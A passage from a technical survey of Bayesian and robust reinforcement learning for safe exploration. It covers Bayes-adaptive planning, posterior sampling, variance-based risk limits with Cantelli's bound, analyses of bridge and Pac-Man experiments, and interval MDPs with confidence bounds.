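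Duff's Bayes-adaptive MDP fixes both problems by including the counts in the state. Write φ for the table of all Dirichlet parameters and φ(s,a,s′) for the entry that belongs to a move from state s to state s′ under action a. The combined state is (s, φ). When the planner takes action a, the probability of moving to (s′, φ′) is

P(s′, φ′ | s, φ, a) = φ(s,a,s′) / Σₓ φ(s,a,x)

if φ′ is the same table as φ with 1 added to the entry φ(s,a,s′), and zero for any other φ′. The next-state probability is the posterior mean, and the count then rises by one. From the parameters (18,4,1), the robot advances with probability 18/23 and its parameters become (19,4,1), or it falls with probability 1/23 and they become (18,4,2).

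This larger model contains no unknown probabilities, so it is an ordinary MDP and the usual equation for the best achievable value applies:

V(s, φ) = maxₐ { R(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ [φ(s,a,s′) / Σₓ φ(s,a,x)] · V(s′, φ′) }

Here R is the reward, which the planner knows, and γ is the discount factor. A policy that achieves this maximum is Bayes-optimal, meaning no other policy has a higher expected total reward under the planner's beliefs. Step-by-step calculation works because the objective is an average, but it fails for some more cautious objectives.

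### The value of information

The two models can lead to different choices. Suppose a planner has two turns and earns 1 for each success. Option K is known to succeed with probability 0.55. Option U's success probability is unknown and has a uniform prior, Beta(1,1), with mean 0.5. In the posterior mean model, K is better on both turns, for an expected total of 1.10. The planner learns nothing about U by using K, so a planner who relied on posterior means would never try U, even with a thousand turns.

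The Bayes-adaptive planner considers what would happen after trying U. A success, with probability 1/2, would change the posterior to Beta(2,1), which has mean 2/3, and the planner would use U again. A failure would lower the mean to 1/3, and the planner would switch to K. The expected total is

0.5 + ½ · (2/3) + ½ · 0.55 = 1.108

Trying U first lowers the chance of success by 0.05 on the first turn and raises it by 0.058 on the second. That gain is the value of information, the amount by which an observation improves later decisions on average. It is positive only because the result can change what the planner does next. The gain grows with the number of turns, so trying U first is worthwhile if K's success rate is below about 0.56 with two turns, or about 0.59 with three.

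Learning U's success probability exactly before the second turn would raise the expected reward on that turn from 0.55 to 0.651. This gain of 0.101 is the value of perfect information, and a single trial provides a little over half of it. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe a method by Dearden and others (1999) that adds the value of perfect information to each action's expected value and takes the action with the highest sum. The method takes little computation, but it only considers the gain from one exploratory step.

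Choices like this one, between options with separate unknown success rates, are bandit problems. The Gittins index solves them exactly. An option's index is the success rate that a known option would need to be equally attractive. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) gives an example with a discount factor of 0.95. An option with a Beta(17,19) posterior has a mean of 0.472 but an index of 0.504, so it is worth trying over a certain reward of 0.5.

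### Searching a tree of possible histories

The index does not extend to MDPs in general, where actions also change the state, and exact calculation soon becomes impossible. With four actions and ten possible next states at every step, there are about 10³² possible histories of 20 steps. Many of these histories lead to the same counts, but Guez and colleagues found that merging them improved their search only marginally.

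Their method, Bayes-adaptive Monte Carlo planning (BAMCP), concentrates on the histories that look most promising. Before each real action, the planner does the following:

1. Draw one transition model from the current posterior.
2. Simulate a run in that model. At each point in the tree of histories, choose the action with the highest value of Q + c√(log N / n). Q is the average reward that earlier simulations collected from that point on after taking the action, n is how often they took it there, N is how often they reached that point, and c is a constant. The second term favours actions that the simulations have rarely tried.
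3. When the run reaches a history that is not yet in the tree, add it, and finish the run with a simple default policy.
4. Use the run's discounted reward to update the averages along its path.
5. Repeat with a new model until time runs out, then take the action with the highest average at the root.

After the real transition, the planner updates the posterior and searches again.

The simulations themselves never update the posterior, which seems odd in a method that is meant to anticipate learning. But the branching of the tree has the same effect as an update. In the two-option example, each simulation draws a success probability p for U from the uniform distribution. Models with a high p reach the "success" branch more often, and the average p among the simulations on that branch is

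E[p²] / E[p] = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3

which is exactly the mean that Bayes' rule gives after a success. Guez and colleagues prove that this holds in general. They also prove that the estimated values converge to the Bayes-optimal ones, within a numerical tolerance, as the number of simulations grows. They have no such guarantee for a limited number of simulations, and they note that the search can go wrong for a long time if the best policy lies in a part of the tree that generally pays poorly.

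A single simulated run visits only a few rows, so BAMCP draws each row only when the run reaches it. This made the search about 35 times faster in a 264-state maze where the agent had to collect three flags. The maze was one of four test tasks, along with two grids that each had a single rewarding cell and a nine-state problem with two loops. Test runs lasted from 1,000 to 20,000 steps, and each method had between 0.25 and 1.5 seconds of planning time per step. The table gives the mean total reward, using the best parameter setting that Guez and colleagues found for each competitor.

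| Method | Two loops | 5×5 grid | 10×10 grid | Maze |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BAMCP | 387.6 | 72.9 | 32.7 | 965 |
| BFS3, another tree search | 382.2 | 66.0 | 10.4 | 241 |
| SBOSS, which merges several sampled models optimistically | 371.5 | 59.3 | 21.8 | 671 |
| BEB, the posterior mean model with a bonus for rarely tried actions | 386.0 | 67.5 | 10.0 | 185 |

BEB almost matched BAMCP on the two loops but got less than a fifth of BAMCP's score in the maze. BEB also needed a different bonus for each task, while BAMCP used one setting throughout. In another experiment, on an infinite grid where rewards depended on hidden row and column parameters, BAMCP collected less reward when Guez and colleagues swapped the row and column priors, because it was then planning for the wrong distribution of grids.

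### Posterior sampling

Posterior sampling, which needs much less computation, goes back to *A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning* (Strens, 2000). It applies the principle of Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, to MDPs. At the start of each fixed-length episode, the planner draws one model from the posterior and finds the policy that would be optimal if that model were true, which requires solving only one ordinary MDP. It follows this policy until the episode ends and then updates the posterior.

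The planner explores because the draws vary. It picks each policy with the posterior probability that the policy is best. In the two-option example, with each turn as an episode, it would try U first with probability 0.45. Its expected total is 1.074, less than the 1.10 from never trying U. It does worse because posterior sampling does not account for how many turns remain, so it explores as readily on the last turn as on the first. Over many turns it does better, because it eventually learns whether U is the better option.

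Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, note that the method is neither Bayes-optimal nor a direct approximation of the Bayes-optimal policy. They justify it by its regret, the reward it loses compared with a planner who knows the true model. Given the data so far, the true model and the sampled model have the same distribution, so the best achievable value is the same on average in both. The expected regret in an episode therefore equals the expected gap between the chosen policy's value in the sampled model and its value in the true model. This gap depends on the rows the policy uses, and using them provides the data that shrinks it.

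For S states, A actions and K episodes of H steps, their bound on the total expected regret is of order S√(AH³K), ignoring logarithms. The bound on average regret per episode therefore falls as 1/√K. It holds for any prior, as long as the regret is averaged over that same prior.

*Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Goo and Hong, 2026) improved this to √(SAH³K), also for any prior. No algorithm can achieve a better rate in the worst case if the transition probabilities may differ between the steps of an episode. If they are the same at every step, as on the ledge, the best possible rate is smaller by a factor of √H. An earlier analysis had reached √(SAH³K) for fixed probabilities with independent Dirichlet rows, so the new proof matters mainly for priors that link the rows.

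An agent can have low long-run regret and still make poor early decisions. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2014) describes an agent that starts in the middle of a corridor and doesn't know which end has the reward. If the agent draws a new model from the posterior at every step, it moves left or right with equal probability and takes about x² steps to reach an end x steps away. A Bayes-optimal agent picks one direction and gets there in x steps. Keeping one draw for a whole episode fixes this particular problem.

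Guez and colleagues also ran a test in which mistakes were heavily penalised. An agent saw a series of mushrooms from a real dataset of 8,124, about half of them edible, and had to eat or ignore each. Eating an edible mushroom earned 5, eating a poisonous one lost 15, and ignoring one earned nothing. Eating at random would lose about 4.6 per mushroom. With no labelled examples, BAMCP still earned a positive return over 150 steps, although its statistical model was only a rough guess. Thompson sampling did worse with the same statistical model, even when both methods received free labelled examples. Following each sampled model for longer, as Osband and colleagues do, made its results worse still.

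BAMCP had no separate caution term in this test. Including the penalty of 15 in its averages was enough to make it selective, which supports the argument for averaging. That support is limited, however, because the agent survived every poisonous mushroom it ate.

### Two recent methods

Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, return to the posterior mean model and change the reward so that the planner explores. Let r be the posterior mean reward of an action, E a measure of the epistemic uncertainty about its reward and next state, and u the ratio of E to its maximum. The planner then maximises the total of

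(1 − u) · r + u · E

For an unfamiliar action, u is close to 1 and the planner mostly pursues uncertainty. As data accumulate, u falls and the planner shifts to pursuing the ordinary reward. Earlier methods such as BEB add a bonus but keep the estimated reward at full weight, even when that estimate is unreliable.

Ma and Lee tested EUBRL on the two-loop problem, with 500 runs of 1,000 steps. A lap takes five steps and gives a reward of 2 on one loop and 1 on the other, so a perfect score is 400. EUBRL averaged 395, posterior sampling 377, and planning with only the posterior mean model 233. Staying on the loop with the smaller reward would score 200, which suggests that the posterior mean planner usually settled there. On a five-state chain with random slips, EUBRL scored 3,473, posterior sampling 3,158 and the posterior mean planner 3,078, a proportionally smaller gap between the highest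 and lowest scores.

They also prove that EUBRL's regret is close to the best possible for a class of priors that includes Dirichlet transition rows with normally distributed rewards. But they construct a two-option problem in which a confident but wrong prior can make the planner choose the worse option for an unlimited number of steps. EUBRL also favors actions because they are uncertain, which is a drawback for a planner concerned with harm. A bad experiment wastes a few steps on the loops but could destroy the robot on the ledge.

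*Reflect-then-Plan* (Jeong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses problems where exploration is too costly or unsafe, so the agent has to learn from a fixed dataset. The test tasks use simulated robots with continuous states, so the agent cannot keep a table of counts. Instead, a neural network converts the agent's recent experience into a distribution over a hidden variable that represents the true dynamics. At each step, the planner draws several values of this variable. For each value, it simulates many action sequences proposed by a previously learned policy and gives more weight to those with higher predicted returns. It then averages the actions over all the sequences and draws.

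Reflect-then-Plan raised the scores of policies from five learning algorithms by an average of 11.6% across 15 datasets, compared with 5.3% for LOOP, an earlier planner. When LOOP received 16 times its usual number of samples, Reflect-then-Plan still scored higher in all six comparisons, but by less than 1.5 points in four of them. Its advantage also depended on how the dynamics changed after training. On a steep slope, a running robot had an average return of 6,238 with Reflect-then-Plan and 3,245 with LOOP, but with a disabled joint the figures were 6,190 and 6,088.

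These results are not a clean test of expected utility. Averaging the best actions under each model is different from choosing the action with the best average outcome. If passing an obstacle on the left is best under half the models and passing it on the right is best under the other half, the average action leads straight into it. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that another sampling method may work better when there are several distinct good plans. They also subtract a penalty for disagreement between learned models, which is a separate caution term of the kind ruled out by the argument for averaging outcomes.

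### Can utilities price a catastrophe?

A policy can do well on average over the posterior and still be disastrous under one of the possible models. Suppose an operator must send 1,000 robots across one of two ledges, and each robot takes one step. On the first ledge, each robot falls independently with probability 1/23. The second ledge has a 1/23 chance of being so weak that every robot falls, and otherwise it is safe. The expected number of falls is about 43 on both, so a planner who adds up a fixed penalty per fall will be indifferent between them, even though the second has a 4% chance of destroying the whole fleet.

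A defender of averaging can reply that the mistake is using a fixed cost per fall, and that if losing the fleet is far more than 23 times as bad as losing 43 robots, the utilities should reflect that. If the cost grows with the square of the number of falls, the second ledge is about 22 times as bad as the first. This reply is sound, but it needs a utility for the total loss, whereas an MDP normally adds up rewards one step at a time. The planner would have to include the running number of falls in the state, which makes the problem larger.

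Exploration can also do permanent damage, which exact averaging takes into account. If a failure of option U ended the run, the planner could not use what it learned from that failure. Trying U first would then be worth 0.5 + ½ · (2/3), or 0.833, so the Bayes-optimal planner would stay with K for 1.10.

The approximate methods offer less protection. Suppose the robot can take or decline one last step, with a reward of 1 for a safe step, −32 for a fall and 0 for declining. Stepping is then worthwhile only if the fall probability is below 1/33. The posterior mean is 1/23, so a planner that averages over the posterior declines the step. Posterior sampling takes the step whenever the drawn fall probability is below 1/33, which happens 49% of the time. The regret bounds do not help here, because they assume that a new episode begins regardless of what happened in the last one.

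The weakness of tree search is that it can miss rare catastrophes. A catastrophe with a one-in-a-million chance per simulation has only about a 1% chance of appearing at all in 10,000 simulations. If it never appears, it has no effect on the plan, however large its penalty. The expected-utility argument justifies the exact solution, so it justifies these methods only to the extent that their solutions come close to the exact one.

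Someone also has to decide how bad a fall is relative to a safe step. If a safe step is worth 1, the decision on the ledge changes when the penalty for a fall passes 22, so knowing only that the penalty is between 10 and 100 does not settle the decision. Choosing these values is harder in medicine. *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (Cleynen, de Saporta and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a cancer patient whose disease may follow parameters that the doctor does not know in advance. The treatment plan has to weigh surgery, chemotherapy, hospital visits and the burden of disease in a single cost function, and the disease may become untreatable and fatal. The paper lists calibrating that function among the main challenges.

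Even if a planner knows exactly how bad a harm would be, its expected loss also depends on its probability. For a harm that has never occurred in the data, that probability depends heavily on the prior. The argument for averaging assumes that the planner accepts the posterior, but many planners have good reason not to accept it fully. They may have chosen the prior for convenience, or left a relevant variable, such as the weather, out of the state. Adding a caution term, or optimising a bad quantile instead of the mean, can then make sense as protection against errors in the posterior. The planner still has to choose how much protection to use, which the posterior does not determine.

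## Limiting risk during exploration with a posterior mean and variance

Reward and safety can be handled separately, with one component learning which actions earn the most reward and another blocking any action whose estimated risk exceeds a fixed limit. This is useful when an operator cannot say how many safe steps would make up for one fall but can say that a 5% chance of a fall is too high. The limit applies from the first step of learning, when an agent that only sought reward would find out about the danger by falling.

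The limit still trades reward against safety, but more crudely. A 5% limit allows a 4.9% risk for a trivial gain but forbids a 5.1% risk for an enormous one. A separate limit therefore makes most sense when the planner's posterior or utilities are in doubt.

### Cautious reinforcement learning

Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2020), in *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints*, used an optimistic and a pessimistic learner. The optimistic learner uses Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the total future reward from each action in each state (the Q-value). It updates this estimate after every step and needs no model of the transition probabilities. The pessimistic learner counts transitions and uses the counts to decide which actions the optimistic learner may try. Hasanbeig and colleagues call the permitted region the "safe padding". It starts small and grows with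 experience.

The agent can identify unsafe states only within a short distance. For each action, the pessimistic learner estimates the probability of entering an unsafe state within H steps, assuming the worst possible action at every later step. It blocks the action if that estimate reaches a fixed limit. On the first visit to a state, it allows only the least risky of the remaining actions. With more visits, it allows more of them and shortens H until the agent looks only one step ahead.

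In one test, a robot had to cross a narrow bridge on a slippery 20-by-20 grid, where 15% of moves went to a random neighbouring cell. Its initial belief was that every move would succeed. With the padding on, the robot never entered an unsafe cell in 500 training episodes, whereas 36.48% of episodes ended in one with the padding off. However, Hasanbeig and colleagues had deliberately set the limit at 0.82, close to the 85% chance that a move goes as intended, and they advise a more conservative setting for an unknown environment. In a Pac-Man game with four ghosts, the padding cut the failure rate over 20,000 episodes from 52.69% to 10.77%.

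The pessimistic learner describes its beliefs as Dirichlet distributions but uses only the observed frequencies, so it would again give the robot on the ledge a fall probability of zero. After trying an action once, it treats the observed result as certain to happen again. It becomes less cautious as visits accumulate, but it doesn't measure how uncertain its risk estimate is.

### Adding the variance

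Mitta and colleagues kept the two learners and gave the pessimistic one a full Dirichlet posterior for every row. At each step, their agent does the following:

1. Observe which nearby states are unsafe. The agent can see up to O steps away.
2. For each available action, compute the plug-in m-step risk by working backwards from the horizon, with m no larger than O.
3. Compute the approximate variance V of that risk from the first-order Taylor expansion.
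4. Combine the two into an upper bound, Φ = (plug-in risk) + √(V · C/(1 − C)), where C is the required confidence.
5. Allow every action whose Φ is at most a fixed limit Φmax. If no action qualifies, allow only those with the lowest plug-in risk.
6. Choose among the allowed actions at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(Q/T). Q is the action's Q-value, and a lower "temperature" T makes the agent favour the best-looking action more strongly.
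7. Observe the next state and the reward, add 1 to the matching Dirichlet parameter, and update the Q-value.

The confidence C(n) starts below 1 and decreases toward zero with n, the number of times the agent has visited the current state. Mitta and colleagues let it fall because the agent may have to try actions it is less sure about to find the best policy.

Step 2 assumes that the agent will behave as safely as it can after the action in question, whereas Hasanbeig and colleagues assumed the least safe behavior. Step 2's assumption fits the pilot who takes one small risk and then lands, but nothing in step 6 makes the agent retreat, so it may take another risk straight away.

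When no action qualifies, the agent enters what Mitta and colleagues call "safety mode", which ignores the variance. They introduced the variance because an agent that looks only at the expected risk might choose an action whose risk is lower on average but much less certain. Safety mode allows this choice in the states that the agent considers most dangerous. The argument for averaging would justify ignoring the variance for a single step, but it would also justify removing the variance term from step 4.

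### The Cantelli bound

Cantelli's inequality limits how often a random quantity can exceed its mean by a given amount. If X has mean μ and variance σ², then for every λ > 0

Pr(X ≥ μ + λ) ≤ σ² / (σ² + λ²)

The proof starts from the fact that, for any constant t ≥ 0, the square (X − μ + t)² is at least (λ + t)² whenever X is at least μ + λ. The average of that square is σ² + t², so the probability that X is at least μ + λ is at most (σ² + t²)/(λ + t)². Choosing t = σ²/λ minimizes this ratio and gives the inequality. Setting the right-hand side to 1 − C and solving for λ gives σ√(C/(1 − C)), the term that the agent adds in step 4.

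For a single step on the ledge, the fall probability has mean 0.0435 and standard deviation 0.0416. At C = 0.95, the standard deviation is multiplied by √19, or 4.36, and added to the mean, which gives a bound of 0.225. The exact 95% credible bound from the beta marginal is 0.127. The table compares the two bounds at several confidence levels.

| Required confidence C | Cantelli bound | Exact credible bound | Posterior probability that the risk is below the Cantelli bound |
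| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 0.225 | 0.127 | 99.6% |
| 0.80 | 0.127 | 0.071 | 94.9% |
| 0.50 | 0.085 | 0.031 | 85.9% |
| 0.20 | 0.064 | 0.010 | 76.8% |
| 0 | 0.043 | 0 | 62.4% |

The Cantelli bound is wider because it holds for every distribution with the same mean and variance. One such distribution puts just over 5% of its probability just below 0.225 and the rest near 0.034, so no smaller bound would hold for all of them. This generality is useful over several steps, where the distribution of the risk has no standard form and a normal approximation can give a bound that is too low. For the ledge, the normal approximation gives a 95% bound of 0.112, but the posterior chance that the fall probability exceeds 0.112 is 7.3%, not 5%.

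Cantelli's bound is wider than the exact bound, so the agent needs more safe trials to reach the same confidence. If a planner starts from the flat prior, sees no falls, and wants 95% confidence that the fall probability is at most 0.01, it needs about 300 safe trials with the exact bound and about 530 with Cantelli's. The exact bound is available for a one-step horizon, so there is no reason to use Cantelli's there.

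The inequality also requires the true mean and variance. For a single step, the Dirichlet formulas give both, so the guarantee is exact, given the posterior. Over several steps, the agent uses the plug-in risk and the Taylor variance instead, and either can be too low. Suppose the robot wears a tether that breaks only at the third fall. Its risk over three steps is p₃³, for which the approximate moments give a "95%" bound of 0.0011. The exact 95% bound is 0.0021, and the posterior probability that the risk is below 0.0011 is only 91%. In other cases, Cantelli's inequality is loose enough that the bound still holds despite the error, but the inequality does not guarantee this. Mitta and colleagues describe their bound as approximate.

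### The bridge experiment

Mitta and colleagues ran their main test on another 20-by-20 grid with a narrow bridge. The agent moved in the chosen direction with probability 0.96 and slipped in some other direction with probability 0.04. It could see two steps ahead and used a two-step risk horizon. An episode ended when the agent reached the goal, entered an unsafe cell or had taken 400 steps. The shortest possible crossing took 22 steps.

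With five actions (four directions and staying put), the three priors were as follows:

- Prior 1 is uniform, with every concentration parameter equal to 1. The average probability of moving in any particular wrong direction is 20%.
- Prior 2 has a parameter of 12 for the intended result and 1 for each of the others, which gives 6.25% for each wrong direction.
- Prior 3 has 96 for the intended result and 1 for each of the others. This gives 1% for each wrong direction, which is the true value.

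Mitta and colleagues averaged the results over ten agents for each setting and repeated the test with four diagonal moves added.

| Setting | Episodes | Crossings, five actions | Unsafe entries, five actions | Crossings, nine actions | Unsafe entries, nine actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prior 1, limit 0.33 | 500 | 404.3 | 54.2 | 299.1 | 173.4 |
| Prior 1, limit 0.01 | 1,500 | 506.0 | 417.9 | 348.9 | 523.2 |
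| Prior 2, limit 0.33 | 500 | 424.3 | 32.1 | 444.7 | 38.9 |
| Prior 2, limit 0.01 | 500 | 384.6 | 0.5 | 17.6 | 14.5 |
| Prior 3, limit 0.01 | 500 | 407.4 | 14.4 | 391.7 | 15.4 |
| Prior 3, limit 0.0033 | 500 | 421.3 | 1.1 | 430.0 | 2.2 |
| Q-learning with a penalty | 1,500 | 414.6 | 990.5 | 367.9 | 1,119.2 |

With five actions, ordinary Q-learning entered an unsafe cell in about two thirds of its episodes and almost never crossed in the first 500. The cautious agents with five actions learned to cross within about 150 to 300 episodes, except under Prior 1 with the 0.01 limit. They learned faster partly because they survived longer in each episode and so saw more of the grid.

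This is good evidence that the full method works better than plain Q-learning on this grid, but much weaker evidence that the variance term helps. The cautious agents could see unsafe cells before reaching them, and most also started with a good prior over where each action leads. The Q-learning agent had neither advantage. The experiment did not include an agent with the same sight and prior that used only the plug-in risk, which would have isolated the effect of the variance term. The published settings also omit the function C(n), so it is hard to tell how much influence the variance had at any stage.

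### Why the accurate prior led to more falls

With five actions and a limit of 0.01, the agents with the accurate Prior 3 entered unsafe cells 14.4 times on average, and those with the vaguer Prior 2 only 0.5 times. Mitta and colleagues attribute the difference to the agents' initial estimates of the chance of slipping into an adjacent unsafe cell, which are 1% under Prior 3 and 6.25% under Prior 2. The paper's maps of visited cells support this explanation. The Prior 3 agent regularly walked through a cell that touched an unsafe one, while the Prior 2 agent went one column further before turning.

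Suppose the agent is two cells from a straight edge of unsafe cells and considers moving next to it. Under Prior 3, the move succeeds with an average probability of 0.96, and the safest action from that cell slips over the edge with probability 0.01. The plug-in risk over two steps is 0.96 × 0.01, or 0.0096, just under the limit. Under Prior 2, it is 0.75 × 0.0625, or 0.047, nearly five times the limit. Early in training, the variance term could block the move under both priors, but once C(n) was close to zero, only the Prior 3 agent could make it.

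So the Prior 3 agent roughly followed its operator's instruction to accept risks of up to 1%. The Prior 2 agent was safer because it overestimated the slip probability about sixfold. An operator who wants fewer falls can lower the limit instead of using Prior 2. Prior 3 with a limit of 0.0033 had 1.1 falls and 421.3 crossings, compared with 384.6 crossings for Prior 2.

Overestimating the danger also did not reliably protect the agent. With nine actions, Prior 2 at the same limit led to 14.5 falls, about as many as Prior 3, and only 17.6 crossings. Mitta and colleagues suggest that the limit was too low for that prior, and the same sort of calculation supports this. If each row lists nine outcomes, Prior 2 gives every wrong direction a probability of 5%, and three of the eight directions lead towards the edge. Even moving away from the edge then has a two-step risk of 0.15 × 0.15, or 0.0225.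 No action meets the limit, so the agent goes into safety mode two cells from the danger. With five actions, moving away had a risk of only 0.0625², or about 0.004, and the agent could keep exploring.

### How the uniform prior got stuck

Prior 1 with the 0.01 limit had the same problem, but worse. Its agents made fewer than 30 crossings in the first 500 episodes, and more than half of the agents still had no good policy after 1,500 episodes. Under a uniform prior, the agent starts with no information about which action leads where. Two cells from the edge, each of the five actions has an estimated risk of 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, so none meets the limit and the agent picks one at random.

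Suppose the agent picks "stay" and succeeds in staying. The row for that action becomes Dirichlet(2,1,1,1,1), and its estimated risk drops to (1/6) × 0.2, or 0.033. "Stay" now has a lower estimate than every other action, so the agent must choose it on the next step, which lowers the estimate again. After 15 successful repetitions the plug-in risk is down to 0.01, and "stay" can eventually pass the ordinary test. The other actions remain at 0.04 because the agent never tries them. Mitta and colleagues saw this happen in one cell, which the agent visited far more often than any other and could leave only by slipping.

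Tightening the limit from 0.33 to 0.01 also made the agents with Prior 1 less safe, raising the share of episodes in which they entered unsafe cells from 11% to 28%. The limit has no effect in safety mode, and with a uniform prior, the action the agent estimates to be least risky near an edge may be an untried one that leads straight over it.

A strict limit can also keep an agent with a better prior from ever trying some good actions. Mitta and colleagues accept this as a drawback of safe learning, since an agent that avoids what it believes to be dangerous may never explore the whole grid. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty for shields, which block unsafe actions in much the same way. In its example, the data place an action's risk between 10% and 30%, and the limit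 is 20%. A shield that uses the upper figure blocks the action and may never collect the data that would narrow the range, while one that uses the lower figure allows the action even though it may be too dangerous.

### Pac-Man

The second experiment used a Pac-Man maze with about ten times as many states, one ghost, the uniform prior and a limit of 0.33. Training stopped once the agent had won more than 75% of its episodes. With a two-step horizon, the agent reached this point after 311 episodes, 77 of them losses, and with a three-step horizon, after 275 episodes, 68 of them losses. Q-learning won none of its 1,500 episodes.

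The loss rate was about 25% for both horizons, but the stopping rule ensures this, so only the number of episodes is informative. Mitta and colleagues ran a single agent at each horizon, so the difference of 36 episodes could easily be chance. They also point out that a longer horizon raises every risk estimate, so it may have helped only in the way that lowering the limit would.

### Does the method bound violations?

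In their abstract, Mitta and colleagues say they aim to keep safety violations "bounded at any point during learning". An earlier workshop version, *Risk-aware Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Cautious Exploration*, uses the same phrase and adds that the method comes with "rigorous theoretical guarantees".

Their only theorem about the risk estimate is the limit theorem for its error, which does not cover the number of violations. The theorem also requires infinitely many visits to every reachable state-action pair, which conflicts with step 5, where the aim is to stop the agent from taking some actions at all. If the agent met this condition, and any of those pairs had a positive chance of leading to an unsafe state, it would enter unsafe states infinitely often. The proof also assumes that every pair is observed the same number of times, which will not happen if the agent prefers some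 actions to others.

The algorithm does support a weaker claim, a bound on the expected number of unsafe entries. The variance term is never negative, so any action that passes the test has a plug-in risk of at most Φmax, and the posterior mean probability of entering an unsafe state on the next step is no higher. If the true model is a draw from the prior, the expected number of unsafe entries over N such decisions is therefore at most N · Φmax. With a limit of 0.01, the bound for a 22-step crossing is 0.22 expected falls. The Prior 3 agents fell 14.4 times in 500 episodes, or about 0.03 times per episode, which is consistent with this bound. For a 400-step episode the bound is 4, which is useless because the episode ends at the first fall.

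This bound grows with N because the agent applies the limit at each step without counting the risk it has already taken. Brorholt and colleagues accept the same feature in their shield to keep the computation manageable. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the agent a budget for the probability of a violation over the whole run. Suppose the robot's fall probability is known to be 1/23 per step and its budget is 0.10. After one safe step, the remaining budget is (0.10 − 1/23)/(22/23), or 0.059. After a second it is 0.016, which is too little for a third step, so the robot has to stop, whereas a limit of 0.10 on each step would let it continue until it fell.

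Safety mode weakens even the N · Φmax bound, because the least risky action can have any level of risk. Brorholt and colleagues use a similar fallback, which allows every action that is nearly as safe as the safest one, and they acknowledge that the guarantee may fail in states where it is used. The budget method needs no fallback, because it requires, before the run begins, a policy whose risk stays within the budget for every transition model consistent with the data. If there are too few data to show that such a policy exists, the agent cannot start with a guarantee. It therefore needs records from earlier runs or a simulator, whereas the agent of Mitta and colleagues can start from a prior alone. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers a guarantee throughout training without such data, but only when the safety-relevant transition probabilities are already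 known.

The decay of C(n) creates another problem because n counts visits to a state, not trials of an action. Suppose the robot has stood at the same point on the ledge 1,000 times but has tried "step" there only 20 times. C(1,000) may be close to zero, and the robot would then judge "step" almost entirely by its mean risk of 0.043. With a limit of 0.05, it would allow the action despite a 32% posterior probability that the risk of falling is above 0.05. The robot learned nothing about stepping from the other 980 visits, but they lowered the confidence it requires.

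*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) keeps the confidence level fixed as the agent explores. Its error bounds hold jointly for all states and time steps with probability at least 1 − δ. The bounds narrow as the agent gathers relevant observations and are infinitely wide where it has none. An untested part of the environment therefore cannot appear safe just because the agent has spent a long time elsewhere.

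## Planning for the worst case within a set of transition probabilities

All the methods so far need a prior, and sometimes nobody can justify one. After 20 trials without a fall, the robot's posterior mean fall probability is 1/23 under a Dirichlet(1,1,1) prior and 1/221 under a Dirichlet(1,1,0.1) prior, and the trials don't show which prior was reasonable. In *What Are the Odds?*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) avoid Bayesian intervals because they want methods that work for Markov systems in general and see no way to justify a particular prior for all of them. A planner can instead keep every model that is plausible given the data and choose the policy with the best worst-case result. This approach develops a game-theoretic one that existed by 1973.

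### The robust MDP and its update

A robust MDP has the usual states, actions and rewards, but it replaces each transition row with an ambiguity set 𝒫(s,a) of possible rows. The best worst-case value satisfies

V(s) = maxₐ min_{p ∈ 𝒫(s,a)} { R(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′) · V(s′) }

The planner picks an action, and an imaginary opponent then picks the row of transition probabilities that makes this action turn out worst. The opponent's choice of one row does not restrict its choice of any other, a property called rectangularity, so the equation can treat each state separately. When the objective is a risk, the planner minimises it and the opponent maximises it.

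In an interval MDP, the most common kind, the set contains every row whose entries lie within given intervals and sum to 1. The opponent can find the worst row by sorting:

1. Give every next state the lowest probability its interval allows.
2. Add the remaining probability to the worst next state until it reaches its upper limit.
3. Continue with the next worst state, and so on, until the row sums to 1.

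No permitted row is worse, because any other choice would move probability from a worse state to a better one.

Suppose each interval on the ledge is the observed frequency plus or minus 0.304, cut off at 0 and 1. Advancing then has a probability between 0.546 and 1, staying between 0 and 0.454, and falling between 0 and 0.304. With one step left, the worst-case risk is 0.304. With two steps left, the risk is 1 after a fall, 0.304 after staying and 0 after advancing. The lower limits use up 0.546 of the probability. Of the remaining 0.454, falling takes 0.304 and staying takes 0.150, so the update gives

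0.304 · 1 + 0.150 · 0.304 + 0.546 · 0 = 0.35

In effect, the opponent has moved 0.304 from advancing to falling. The result is about seven times the plug-in risk of 0.051.

### Three limits for a fall that never happened

The radius of 0.304 comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of bounded, independent observations is likely to lie from its expected value. For n trials and an error rate δ, the two-sided radius is

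√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

With n = 20 and δ = 0.05, the radius is 0.304. It does not depend on the outcomes of the trials, so it would be the same if the robot had fallen ten times.

The exact binomial method, or Clopper–Pearson interval, computes a bound from the counts. A robot with fall probability x completes 20 trials safely with probability (1 − x)^20. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a one-sided upper bound of 0.139. On any riskier ledge, a run of 20 safe trials would occur less than 5% of the time. This bound is lower than the Hoeffding bound of 0.304 partly because the Hoeffding bound is two-sided. When both are one-sided, the exact method reduces the bound from 0.274 to 0.139, and when both are two-sided, from 0.304 to 0.168, which is roughly half in each case.

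Both are confidence bounds. Whatever the true fall probability is, the procedure produces limits that contain it in at least 95% of repeated datasets.

The imprecise Dirichlet model, which Peter Walley introduced in 1996 according to *Direct Nonparametric Predictive Inference Classification Trees* (2021), keeps the Dirichlet update but uses many priors at once. It includes every Dirichlet prior with a given total concentration s. Each has parameters s·tᵢ, where the t's are positive and sum to 1. After N trials with nᵢ results of type i, the posterior mean for outcome i is

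(nᵢ + s·tᵢ) / (N + s)

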